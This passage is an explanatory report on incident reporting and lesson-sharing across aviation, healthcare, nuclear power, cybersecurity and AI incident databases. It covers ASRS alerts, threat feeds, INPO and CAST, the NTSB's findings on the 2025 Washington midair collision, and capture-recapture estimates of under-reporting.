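2. ASRS passed the problem to the airport.
3. The airport and its controllers tried several brightness settings, told pilots about the test and asked for their opinions after landing.
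4. The pilots agreed on a lower setting, and the airport made it the default.

ASRS could not have worked out the right brightness from the report. The airport only needed to know that there was a problem, and could then run its own test.

Many alerts achieve less. Of the replies ASRS received between 1999 and 2012, 27% described action taken because of the alert and 11% described action still under way. But 19% disputed the facts and 10% said there was too little information to act on, which is a drawback of sending out reports that nobody has investigated. NASA figures show that only 24% to 36% of alerts drew a reply each year from 1999 to 2006. If 27% of those replies described completed action, recipients confirmed it for only 6% to 10% of alerts, though some who did not reply may also have acted.

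### Different outputs for different readers

Alerts suit hazards that one organisation can fix. ASRS has other outputs for problems that involve many people or become visible only across many reports.

| Output | Main readers | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alert Bulletins and For Your Information notices | Organisations that can fix the hazard | More than 8,150 issued by April 2026 |
| *CALLBACK*, a monthly bulletin | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff | Typically over 1.5 million reads a year |
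| Online database | Anyone | More than 420,000 searches since 2006 |
| Quick Responses, usually within two to ten working days | Government agencies | 145 by the end of 2023 |
| Research studies | Regulators, researchers and the industry | 64 by the end of 2023 |

*CALLBACK* prints excerpts from reports with commentary. In some issues, a pilot's story stops at the moment of decision so that readers can consider what they would have done. NASA ASRS's *Program Outputs* also describes *Directline*, a periodical launched in 1991 with longer articles for airline managers, safety officers and trainers. A pilot can use a story about somebody else's mistake on the next flight, but a training manager needs to know whether the mistake is common enough to justify changing a course.

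Searching for similar events can show that an odd event is part of a pattern. One pilot told ASRS that an aircraft's wings had oscillated after light turbulence at about 40,000 feet. The aircraft had winglets (upturned wingtips) added after it was built. The cause could have been a fault in that one aircraft, but the FAA looked further and found about 40 similar incidents. According to Hooey, the agency's certification staff then began to consider corrective action.

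Several people may also report the same event. After an incident on a Charlotte taxiway in August 2025, NASA ASRS (2025) merged reports from the captain, the relief pilot and the pilot flying into one record. Merging prevents double counting and brings together different details that each person may have noticed. In the study of wildlife collisions that Wei and Heim cite, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% that came from other sources.

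### Too many reports in England

ASRS can have two people read every report because it receives roughly 100,000 a year. By the mid-2010s, England's National Reporting and Learning System was receiving at least 1.5 million a year. Spending five minutes on each would have required nearly 80 full-time staff. National reviewers therefore concentrated on reports of death and severe harm, so a near miss with an important lesson could easily go unread.

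Careful reading of reports did produce useful results. For *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England* (2014), Donaldson, who had chaired the original expert group, and two colleagues analysed reports of 2,010 deaths. In about a third of these deaths, staff had failed to recognise or properly manage the patient's deterioration. This finding gave hospitals a clearer priority than a count of deaths would have.

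But critics argued that healthcare was collecting too many reports and doing too little with them. Hospitals had copied aviation's reporting forms without its long tradition of investigating what was reported. Falls made up about a fifth of the reports, and people learned little from one more report of an ordinary fall. Managers also couldn't tell from a drop in reports whether patients were safer or staff had grown tired of reporting. *Incident reporting and patient safety* similarly describes monthly incident counts as largely uninformative, except as a measure of how willing staff are to report.

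The critics proposed using reports mainly to decide what to investigate. A nurse who reports that a patient received somebody else's medicine has already provided enough information to justify an inquiry, and extra questions on the form may only produce guesses. This is persuasive for rare or surprising events, but less so for common ones, where no single case seems worth investigating but the total harm is large. A hospital could count common events from patients' records instead of relying on busy staff to report them.

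England has since changed both the database and the investigations. The Learn from Patient Safety Events service started in 2021 and had fully replaced the old system by mid-2024. General practices and other small providers can enter events directly on a website, and staff can also record risks and examples of good care. The service covers psychological as well as physical harm, and NHS England plans to use machine learning to help analyse the reports. Easier and broader reporting could add to the overload if analysis does not keep up.

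A separate change in 2022 answers the critics more directly. Hospitals previously had to investigate every incident that met the definition of "serious", normally within 60 working days. The new Patient Safety Incident Response Framework lets them choose which events to study in depth, based on how much they expect to learn. A hospital that has already investigated ten similar falls can spend its time improving the ward instead. But a hospital could also use this freedom to avoid an embarrassing investigation, so somebody outside it has to check its choices.

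### Categories and narratives

An analyst can search a million reports only if the reports share something, such as a code for the type of event. But codes leave out whatever their designers did not expect to matter. The coded fields in the Charlotte notice show that the crew asked for clarification and that the controller helped. Only the captain's narrative shows that the controller already knew about the mismatch, which suggests that the airport's real problem was failing to make pilots aware of it.

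Charles Billings, who helped to design ASRS, thought the value of incident reporting came from studying narratives "in all their contextual richness" and not from counting events. Codes and narratives work best together, since codes help an analyst find 50 similar reports and the narratives then help explain them.

AI incident databases have no agreed set of codes. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that classify incidents by cause from those that classify them by harm. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the incident might fall under gaps in the training data in one taxonomy and physical health in another. A developer looking for similar faults needs classification by cause and a health regulator needs classification by harm, so a database can reasonably use both. The AI Incident Database offers several taxonomies, but its editors have not applied any of them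 to every record.

Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI methods drawn up before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the list solves that problem but makes new incidents harder to compare with old ones.

The timing of questions about causes also matters. Under the European Commission's template for serious AI incidents, reporters first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive cause in the final report. The OECD's framework requires more detailed causal categories from the start. That makes early reports easier to compare, but a reporter who has to choose on the first day between "human error" and "overreliance" may choose wrongly.

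### Shared formats and threat feeds

Cybersecurity groups exchange far more records than people could read, so they need formats that computers can process. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a standard format for describing threats, and Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is a standard way for computers to send and request those descriptions. A bank's software can receive a STIX record from a company the bank has never dealt with and add the network address it lists to a block list within seconds.

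STIX can also describe the attacker, the malicious software, the recommended response and the links between them, but most of this is optional. Apart from basic details such as an identifier and dates, an indicator needs only a pattern to look for, such as an internet address, and the language the pattern is written in. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that most of the indicators in the government's free service, AIS, had too little context to help people decide what to do.

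Suppose a supermarket chain receives the address of a suspicious server and blocks it. The server also hosts a supplier's website, so staff can no longer place orders. If the sender had explained that attackers used the server from 3 to 5 May to collect stolen passwords, the chain could have searched its records for those three days and reset the passwords of anyone who had connected. It might not have needed to block the server.

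Lists of indicators, known as threat feeds, also overlap little. Vector Guo Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malicious files in *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019). Most addresses appeared in only one feed. When the team separately recorded computers scanning the internet for weaknesses, most feeds contained fewer than 2% of them. Some feeds also listed addresses belonging to popular websites, so a firm that blocked every listed address would cut its own staff off from those sites.

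Expensive feeds had a similar problem. *A different cup of TI?* (2020), by Bouwman and other colleagues, examined two leading commercial services. Both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators for those groups matched. When both listed the same indicator, one listed it a month later than the other on average.

Low overlap may mean that each service sees only a small part of what attackers use. If two services each list 1,000 of a group's addresses, chosen independently, and 30 appear on both lists, the group has roughly

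1,000 × 1,000 / 30 ≈ 33,000 addresses

and each service has found about 3% of them. A second subscription would nearly double the number of addresses a firm could block but still miss 94%. The estimate would be too high if the services watch different regions, or if many of the listed addresses are harmless.

In 14 interviews with security professionals, customers seemed less worried about coverage than the researchers expected and placed more weight on saving their analysts' time. A small team, for example, may get more from ten explained threats than from 10,000 addresses it has no time to check. A sharing group that reports its success as the number of indicators exchanged is therefore using a measure its members may not value.

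### Sorting reports with language models

Language models could reduce the reading workload that limits ASRS and overwhelmed England's system. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested automating one part of this work that editors do by hand, matching a new report to an incident already in the AI Incident Database.

The database shows why matching words is not enough. After a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, one headline mentioned a "bear repellent discharge" and 54 workers treated, while another mentioned an accident that sent 24 workers to hospital. The team used a language model to turn each report and each known incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measured how closely two lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

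similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, where 1 means the directions are identical. The software ranks every known incident by its similarity to the new report, and an editor can then check the top few.

| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Matching words | 58.4% |
| Language model, titles only | 77.2% |
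| Language model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |
| The same model, trained on reports in order of arrival | 95.3% |

Even with the best result, an editor would not find the right incident among the first three for about nine of the 475 test reports. As the team added training reports in order of arrival, accuracy fell to 88.3% at one stage before recovering.

These figures are little evidence of how well the software would recognise a new incident, because every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database. The software's ranking always puts some incident first, even if none of them match. If an editor accepted a wrong match, a new kind of failure could go unnoticed in an old record. Treating a known incident as new would only inflate the count, so editors should probably reject doubtful matches.

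Similar wording can also hide different causes. Two warehouse robots might injure workers in the same way, one because of a faulty sensor and the other because a manager had disabled a safety limit. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook such causes. The method used a small model that ran on an ordinary computer. The much stronger models available by late 2026 could compare causes as well as descriptions, but an analyst would still have to check the causes they suggest, because a brief report may not contain enough evidence to choose between them.

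NASA has been cautious about using AI to process reports. One of the 640 public comments it received in 2025 recommended using language models to summarise reports and find safety issues. Another warned that automated processing would probably harm safety if it could not guarantee anonymity. NASA replied that it and the FAA were considering "enhanced processing techniques", if they had the resources. Running a model on NASA's own computers would avoid sending reports to an outside company, but reporters would still have to trust NASA to delete everything the model had stored.

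### Feedback to reporters

People who report incidents also want to know what happened next, and a lack of feedback was a common complaint in the hospital surveys.

There is some evidence that better feedback increases reporting. *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (Evans and others, 2007) compared similar South Australian hospital units with and without a package of improvements, which included training, easier ways to report and more feedback. Reports rose by an extra 60 per 10,000 days of inpatient care and an extra 40 per 10,000 emergency visits. Because the units received the whole package at once, the study can't show how much of the increase came from feedback.

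The content of the feedback probably matters. *Feedback from incident reporting* (2009), by Jonathan Benn and colleagues, reviewed 23 healthcare reporting systems and distinguished five kinds of feedback, from acknowledging a report to telling staff about completed changes. Staff can see that reporting was worth their time if they hear, for example, that the pharmacy has moved two similar-looking drugs to different shelves, but an automatic thank-you message only confirms that their report arrived.

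Confidentiality makes personal feedback harder. ASRS can't tell the Charlotte captain whether the airport updated its charts, because it no longer knows who the captain is. It has to rely on publications such as *CALLBACK*, and in 2025 commenters asked NASA to do more to show how reports led to changes. One solution would be to give each reporter a random code and post updates under it on a public website. The captain could then follow the report's progress without giving a name.

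## Getting lessons acted on

ASRS cannot require anyone to respond to its alerts, and most sharing groups cannot require their members to respond either. People had recognised the danger before three of the best-documented accidents in nuclear power and aviation. The cases differ in who knew, who was told and who could have acted.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage.

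Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) built the reactor at Three Mile Island. Early in 1978, before the accident there, one of its senior engineers warned colleagues that operators needed more precise instructions. That April, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility, sent B&W a report raising a similar concern. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the internal warning "fell between the cracks". B&W took nine months to answer the outside engineer and never passed the concern on to its customers. It also did not tell them that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors.

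On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Davis-Besse had done, and about half the reactor core melted. The commission concluded that B&W could have prevented the accident by heeding the warning its engineer had issued 13 months earlier.

However, telling the plant might not have been enough. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants. Their summaries sometimes took months to reach the right person, and the employee who reviewed them for the training department often took several more months to get to them. The department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

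The plant had not learned much from its own experience either. A relief valve had stuck open there a year before the accident, and the plant installed an indicator light in response. The light showed that a signal had gone out to close the valve, but not whether the valve had closed, which added to the operators' confusion on 28 March.

### Blayais and Fukushima

On 27 December 1999 a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dyke at Blayais, a nuclear plant in south-west France. The flood disabled safety pumps at two of the four reactors, and the storm cut some of the plant's connections to the grid. Staff kept the reactors safe. The owner, Électricité de France, had already concluded that the dyke was too low but had postponed raising it.

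France's nuclear safety institute published a report on the flood within weeks. French authorities had the power to act on it, and the company reassessed the flood risk at all its plants and strengthened their defences. No authority could require operators in other countries to do the same.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) kept most of the emergency generators at its Fukushima Daiichi plant in basements. In 2006, after a tsunami had flooded pumps at an Indian plant, TEPCO told a study group set up by Japan's regulator that a 14-metre wave could cut off all power at one of the Fukushima reactors. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers asked for further study instead of building defences, and the regulator did not receive the figure until 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, and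 three reactors melted down.

In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), James Acton and Mark Hibbs argued that TEPCO could have protected the plant by moving its emergency power supplies to higher ground or into watertight rooms. They noted that several European countries had improved their defences after Blayais. But a Japanese engineer could reasonably have seen a storm surge in a French estuary as a different problem from a tsunami. Japanese courts later acquitted former TEPCO executives of negligence, partly because the judges did not consider the 2008 estimate reliable enough. Japan's regulator also had no clear legal power to make existing plants meet new standards until after the accident.

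### The collision at Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines passenger jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board both. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac that passed under the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner.

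Radar had recorded 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, according to the final accident report, the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). In each, the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. There were 944,179 airline take-offs and landings in the same period. In 85 of the encounters, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Many of the 15,214 may have been routine, because the counts don't show whether a pilot could see the other aircraft and had agreed to keep clear of it, but the 85 closest are harder to dismiss as routine.

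Controllers in the airport's tower had identified the danger without these counts. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, a group of them proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway approach. Members of the group told investigators they never learned why managers did not adopt the idea. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB could not obtain any record of the requests or a reply.

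In 2022 the controllers made a smaller request: that the helicopter chart mark three "hotspots", including the place where the aircraft later collided. One controller told investigators, in an interview quoted by The Air Current, that if they could not move the route, they needed "at the bare minimum" to draw attention to the problem. The FAA's charting office refused because its charts used hotspots only for dangers on the ground.

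The table shows what each organisation knew. It draws on the final report and the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

| Organisation | What it knew | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Tower controllers | Where a collision was likely | They could propose a route change but not approve one |
| FAA managers | They had access to nearly all the data | Staff reviewed encounters mainly for broken rules, and the FAA had no record of its required annual route reviews |
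| PSA Airlines | Its own pilots' reports and cockpit alerts | It could not see the radar data, and shared data arrived three to six months late |
| US Army | Very little; its pilots had filed no reports of near collisions in the area | It did not monitor its helicopters' flight data or take part in ASIAS, the airlines' data-sharing programme |
| Other helicopter operators | Little, because nobody routinely told them when they had set off an airliner's collision alarm | One operator changed its procedures once it found out |

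One common measure also made the airport look safer than average. Airliners carry equipment that tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision is likely. Near Reagan National it did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But it does not give these instructions to a descending airliner below 900 feet, so it gave none where Route 4 passed under the approach. A separate automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none as a near collision.

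The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the cause, and poor data sharing only as a contributing factor. That order seems right, because better sharing would have helped the Army and PSA, but the FAA already had the data, the proposal and the power to move the route. The FAA removed the dangerous section from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision and 12 years after the near miss that had led controllers to ask for a change.

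### How nuclear operators put pressure on each other

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident to make careless operators improve before they damaged the whole industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls it unusual that the operators oversee INPO but have given it "ample authority" to press any one of them to change.

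Suppose a backup pump fails at one plant because a mechanic used the wrong grease:

1. The plant reports the failure to INPO, whose staff look for similar events elsewhere.
2. INPO sends a notice to all plants. Its most serious notices contain recommendations that every plant has to answer. Four days after the Fukushima tsunami, for example, INPO told US plants to check their defences against floods and power loss, and gave them a month to report back.
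3. Between visits, INPO monitors performance data. American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how managers can compare the reactors at one station with each other, and how head offices can compare their plants with the rest of the industry.
4. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants inspects the plant and checks what it did about earlier notices. If the mechanics still have the wrong grease, the team records an "area for improvement" and the plant has to fix it.
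5. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Chief executives see the grades at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the heads of the others.

A bad grade can also cost money. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, reported that the nuclear industry's mutual insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. The blogger Jack Devanney, a critic of the regulator, writes that getting insurance would be nearly impossible for a US plant outside INPO. Federal law makes all operators contribute to the cost of a major accident at any one plant, which strengthens their interest in each other's safety.

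Executives put more weight on the involvement of their peers. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of one utility called chief executives' participation the key to INPO's success. US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. These figures measure reliability rather than safety, and operators had commercial reasons to improve reliability anyway.

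INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years, but this peer pressure had little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then condemned the owner's management in a letter that reached its board, and the company's chairman and president left within months. The sociologist Joseph Rees, who tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that INPO is effective partly because it has the backing of a regulator that can close plants.

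INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), had less outside backing because its members worked under many different regulators and insurers. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, to exchange reports and review each other's plants. TEPCO was a member. Before Fukushima, some members went much longer between reviews than US plants did. WANO has since made its reviews more frequent and extended them to emergency preparation and some aspects of plant design. Japanese operators created their own version of INPO in 2012.

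### Pressure that the public cannot see

INPO does not publish its grades or its inspection reports, so people who live near a plant can't find out whether its peers consider it badly run. An anti-nuclear group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, tried to get INPO reports from the NRC under the public-records law. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against the group because INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not normally release them to the public.

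Defenders reply that privacy makes INPO's inspections more thorough, because staff speak more openly in confidence. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, NRC chair Ho Nieh calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC also inspects plants itself and publishes the results. In 1991, GAO found that the NRC had access to INPO's evaluations, but it found no evidence that the NRC used them in place of its own inspections.

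The same review found a weakness in this defence. In some cases the NRC had not issued a notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry, so the public did not receive the warning.

Outsiders also can't judge how well INPO does its job. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the reactor's cooling water. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither the NRC nor INPO had stopped it. The NRC had to account publicly for its part, but INPO's earlier evaluations of the plant remained private.

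Keeping each plant's grade private seems defensible as long as a regulator also inspects the plants and publishes its findings. There is less reason to keep the lessons private. INPO could publish its main recommendations and the share of plants that have completed each one. The public could then see whether operators act on warnings, while what employees said would stay confidential.

### Agreeing on a fix in aviation

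The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) gets lessons acted on by letting the organisations that must make a change help choose it. In 1997 a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal airline accidents within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed CAST to work towards that goal.

Suppose airliners keep running off the ends of runways. One CAST team studies past accidents, along with data from ASIAS, and lists changes that might have prevented them. It scores each change from 0 to 6 on three questions: how many of the accidents it would have prevented if it had worked perfectly (power), how likely it is to work in practice (confidence), and how relevant the problem will be in future (applicability). The team then combines the scores:

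effectiveness = power × (confidence / 6) × (applicability / 6)

A cockpit alarm that warns of a landing too far down the runway might score 5 for power, 5 for confidence and 4 for applicability, which gives 2.8. A leaflet reminding pilots to land earlier might score 3, 2 and 4, which gives 0.7. A second team considers whether each change is practical, including its cost and the time it would take. If CAST's members agree on the alarm, they adopt a plan that assigns the work. The manufacturer might develop the alarm while the airlines train pilots to use it. Another team tracks whether the work has been done and whether the risk has fallen.

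The FAA says the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. Whatever CAST's share of the improvement, its plans make someone responsible for carrying out each change, which was never the case for the controllers' proposals at Washington.

The drawback of relying on agreement is that members are unlikely to adopt a change that one of them strongly opposes. CAST also concentrates on risks shared by airlines across the country, so it can easily miss a dangerous helicopter route at a single airport. ASIAS analysts had noticed some collision alarms near two bridges in Washington, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record the lower-level alerts that might have revealed the problem closer to the runway.

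### Investigators who publish their advice

The NTSB has no regulatory power and relies on public pressure, whereas INPO uses private pressure. The Department of Transportation must reply to NTSB recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. The NTSB then publicly grades the response. For example, when the FAA closed part of Route 4 and restricted the use of nearby runways, the NTSB marked its urgent recommendation "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action".

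A regulator can still reject a recommendation. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require air tours in busy areas to carry cockpit equipment that shows nearby aircraft and sounds an alarm. The FAA replied in November 2024 that its existing rules were adequate. The collision at Washington happened two months later. Homendy describes a simulation in which similar equipment would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact, about 40 seconds earlier than the alert they received. Accepting the recommendation would not have put the equipment in that airliner, because the recommendation covered only tour flights. But an FAA official supported a much wider requirement at the NTSB's hearing, which suggests that the FAA had refused earlier more because of its priorities than because of technical doubts.

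The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in its final report on the collision, several of them about who finds out about a danger. It asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It also asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to audit the FAA's data sharing and publish the results, so that the FAA would not be alone in judging its progress.

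The US government tried to copy this model in cybersecurity. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year with members from government and industry. Its most influential report, published in 2024, was about Chinese hackers breaking into US officials' Microsoft email accounts. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft accepted responsibility, and its chief executive told staff to put security ahead of new features. The board could not compel any of this, but Microsoft had large government contracts to protect and its customers could read the report.

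The board was much weaker than the NTSB in other respects. Its members served part-time, some worked for companies with a commercial interest in the findings, and it could not force anyone to provide evidence. It also never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, which Biden's order had named as its first subject.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. The board had just begun investigating how the Salt Typhoon hackers got into US telecom networks, and it never published its findings. Congress had not written the board into law, so the department could end its work with a memo.

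The NTSB is better protected, because abolishing it would take an act of Congress, but its members are less secure. President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, during the investigation of the Washington collision.

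## Measuring under-reporting and effects on safety

Sharing mechanisms often publish how many reports they receive, but this number is a poor guide to safety because it combines two quantities that are hard to observe:

reports = incidents × share of incidents that people report

Reports can increase even as safety improves. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 medication errors in a year and staff report 20% of them. The next year errors fall to 800, but staff report 40% because managers have stopped punishing people, so reports rise from 200 to 320. When Danish air traffic controllers gained immunity, their reports rose about 65-fold in a year, which is too large an increase to be explained by greater danger alone.

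Collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds, show the same effect on a larger scale. *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2023* (Dolbeer, Begier and colleagues) shows that reported strikes on commercial aircraft at a group of US passenger airports rose from 12.70 per 100,000 take-offs and landings in 2000 to 39.03 in 2023. But the rate of damaging strikes, which are harder to overlook, barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.45. The average weight of the birds fell from 0.76 kg to 0.27 kg, so people were probably reporting strikes on small birds that they used to ignore.

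Some news outlets took the rising count of reported wildlife strikes to mean that the danger was growing. Dolbeer, Begier and Weller (2018), in *The National Wildlife Strike Database*, argue that total strikes are not a valid measure of how well an airport manages wildlife. About half of collisions with Canada geese damage the aircraft, compared with less than 1% of collisions with swallows, so an airport that reports every swallow strike can look worse than one where aircraft hit geese more often.

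Some of the increase in reports may still reflect more strikes. FAA's *Supporting Statement A* attributes the increase to both better reporting and growing wildlife populations. More traffic does not always explain such increases. *Managing the Risks* (Mendonca, Keller and Wang, 2017) found that bird-strike reports at Indiana's passenger airports rose by 343% between 2001 and 2014, while take-offs and landings fell by 39%.

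### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Capture-recapture can be used to estimate the total number of incidents if two independent sources record them. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose pilots at an airport report 60 bird strikes in a year and ground staff find traces of 100. Twenty strikes are on both lists, so the ground staff found a third of those that the pilots reported. If they also found a third of all strikes, their 100 must be a third of the total. In general, if two sources record n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m, the total is

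N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (60 × 100) / 20 = 300

The pilots therefore reported 20% of the strikes, and 160 strikes are on neither list. The earlier estimate of how many addresses a group of attackers uses relied on the same formula.

The answer is wrong if one source influences the other. In each row below, the true number of strikes is 300.

| How the lists are linked | Pilots (n₁) | Ground staff (n₂) | Both (m) | Estimate |
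|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not linked | 60 | 100 | 20 | 300 |
| Ground staff search the runway after each pilot's report and find 20 more of the pilots' strikes | 60 | 120 | 40 | 180 |
| Pilots don't report ten strikes because they know ground staff have recorded them | 50 | 100 | 10 | 500 |

Two sources can also be linked because both tend to record the same obvious incidents. Suppose there are 100 strikes with large birds and 900 with small ones, and each source independently records 90% of the large and 10% of the small. Each list then has 180 strikes, 90 of them shared, and the formula gives a total of 360 instead of 1,000. Applying the formula separately to large and small birds gives the right answers, 100 and 900, but analysts can make this correction only for differences that somebody has recorded.

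Analysts also have to recognise when two reports describe the same incident. If de-identification has removed the date and place, they will miss some matches, which makes m too small and the estimate too high. A mechanism that merges duplicate reports should therefore keep a count of them. In 2023, 17% of the wildlife strikes in the FAA's database appeared in more than one type of report.

### How many wildlife strikes people report

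The 91% estimate that Wei and Heim cite comes from a 2015 study by Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife biologist. Mendonca and colleagues specify that it covers commercial aircraft at airports certificated for passenger service. Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015) cites Dolbeer's work for the FAA that year, which found that only 47% of strikes were reported between 2009 and 2013. The lower figure may also include private aircraft, whose pilots seem to report much less, but the two sources don't explain the difference.

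An earlier study shows how much these estimates depend on the method. Dolbeer (2009), in *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*, took 27 airports with well-established wildlife programmes and assumed that they reported every strike. They had 29.23 reported strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings between 2004 and 2008. Other passenger airports had 6.50 in the same states and 7.11 elsewhere. Weighted by traffic, the average for all the airports was

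0.20 × 29.23 + 0.38 × 6.50 + 0.42 × 7.11 ≈ 11.3

If every airport really had 29.23 strikes, people were reporting 11.3 / 29.23, or 39%, of the total.

The assumption that all airports have equally many strikes is weak, because an airport with a serious bird problem has more reason to hire a biologist. The 27 airports also reported 3.6 times as many damaging strikes as the others in their states. If every airport reported all its damaging strikes, and the same share of strikes caused damage everywhere, the 27 had 3.6 times as many strikes overall. The other airports would then have reported about 80% of their strikes, not 22%. Airports probably fail to report some damaging strikes too, so the true figure could be anywhere between 22% and 80%.

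Dolbeer also compared the FAA's database with an engine manufacturer's list of birds that had gone into its engines. The database contained 128 of the 299 cases from 1990 to 1994, or 43%, and 247 of the 297 from 2004 to 2008, or 83%. This is good evidence that reporting improved, but the reporting rate for all strikes is probably below 83%, because a bird in an engine is harder to ignore than one that hits a wing.

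Even so, Dolbeer considered a 39% reporting rate enough to track national trends and identify the most dangerous species, and advised against compulsory reporting. Individual airports needed fuller records, because an airport that reports few of its strikes can't tell which birds to keep away. The FAA gets this much reporting without promising confidentiality, perhaps because the form takes about five minutes and reporters can have the bird identified for free.

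### How many patient harms hospitals record

In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Medical reviewers first looked for harm to hospital patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded that harm, and found that they had recorded 14% of it. All 189 hospitals surveyed had such systems, and administrators relied heavily on them to find problems.

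The 2025 follow-up began with 299 harms among 770 patients, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of the harms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. They had therefore recorded between about 35% and 51%, depending on the unclear cases.

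The second review also counted records from other systems, such as those that track infections, which may explain some of the apparently large improvement on 14%. HHS OIG concluded only that hospitals "may have improved". Both reviews could also have missed harm that never reached a patient's medical record, so the true share that hospitals recorded may be even lower.

According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, when staff did not record an event, they often did not regard it as harm or said they did not normally record events of that kind. Fear does not seem to explain many of these gaps, so a promise of immunity would do little to close them, but a clearer definition of harm might help. The inspector general recommended that federal agencies develop common definitions.

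Hospitals investigated few of the harms they recorded and made improvements after even fewer. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 94 harms hospitals had recorded, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside authority, but they reported only five.

### Whether reporting reduces harm

Better reporting is useful only if it leads to fewer or less serious incidents. Some of the best evidence comes from US laws on data breaches, because states adopted different rules at different times. Some states began requiring companies to notify the attorney general of breaches. Kesari's 2023 study compared these states with a weighted combination of states that had no such rule, and found that complaints of identity theft were 10.1% lower than the comparison predicted. In states that closed the loophole for encrypted data,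 complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

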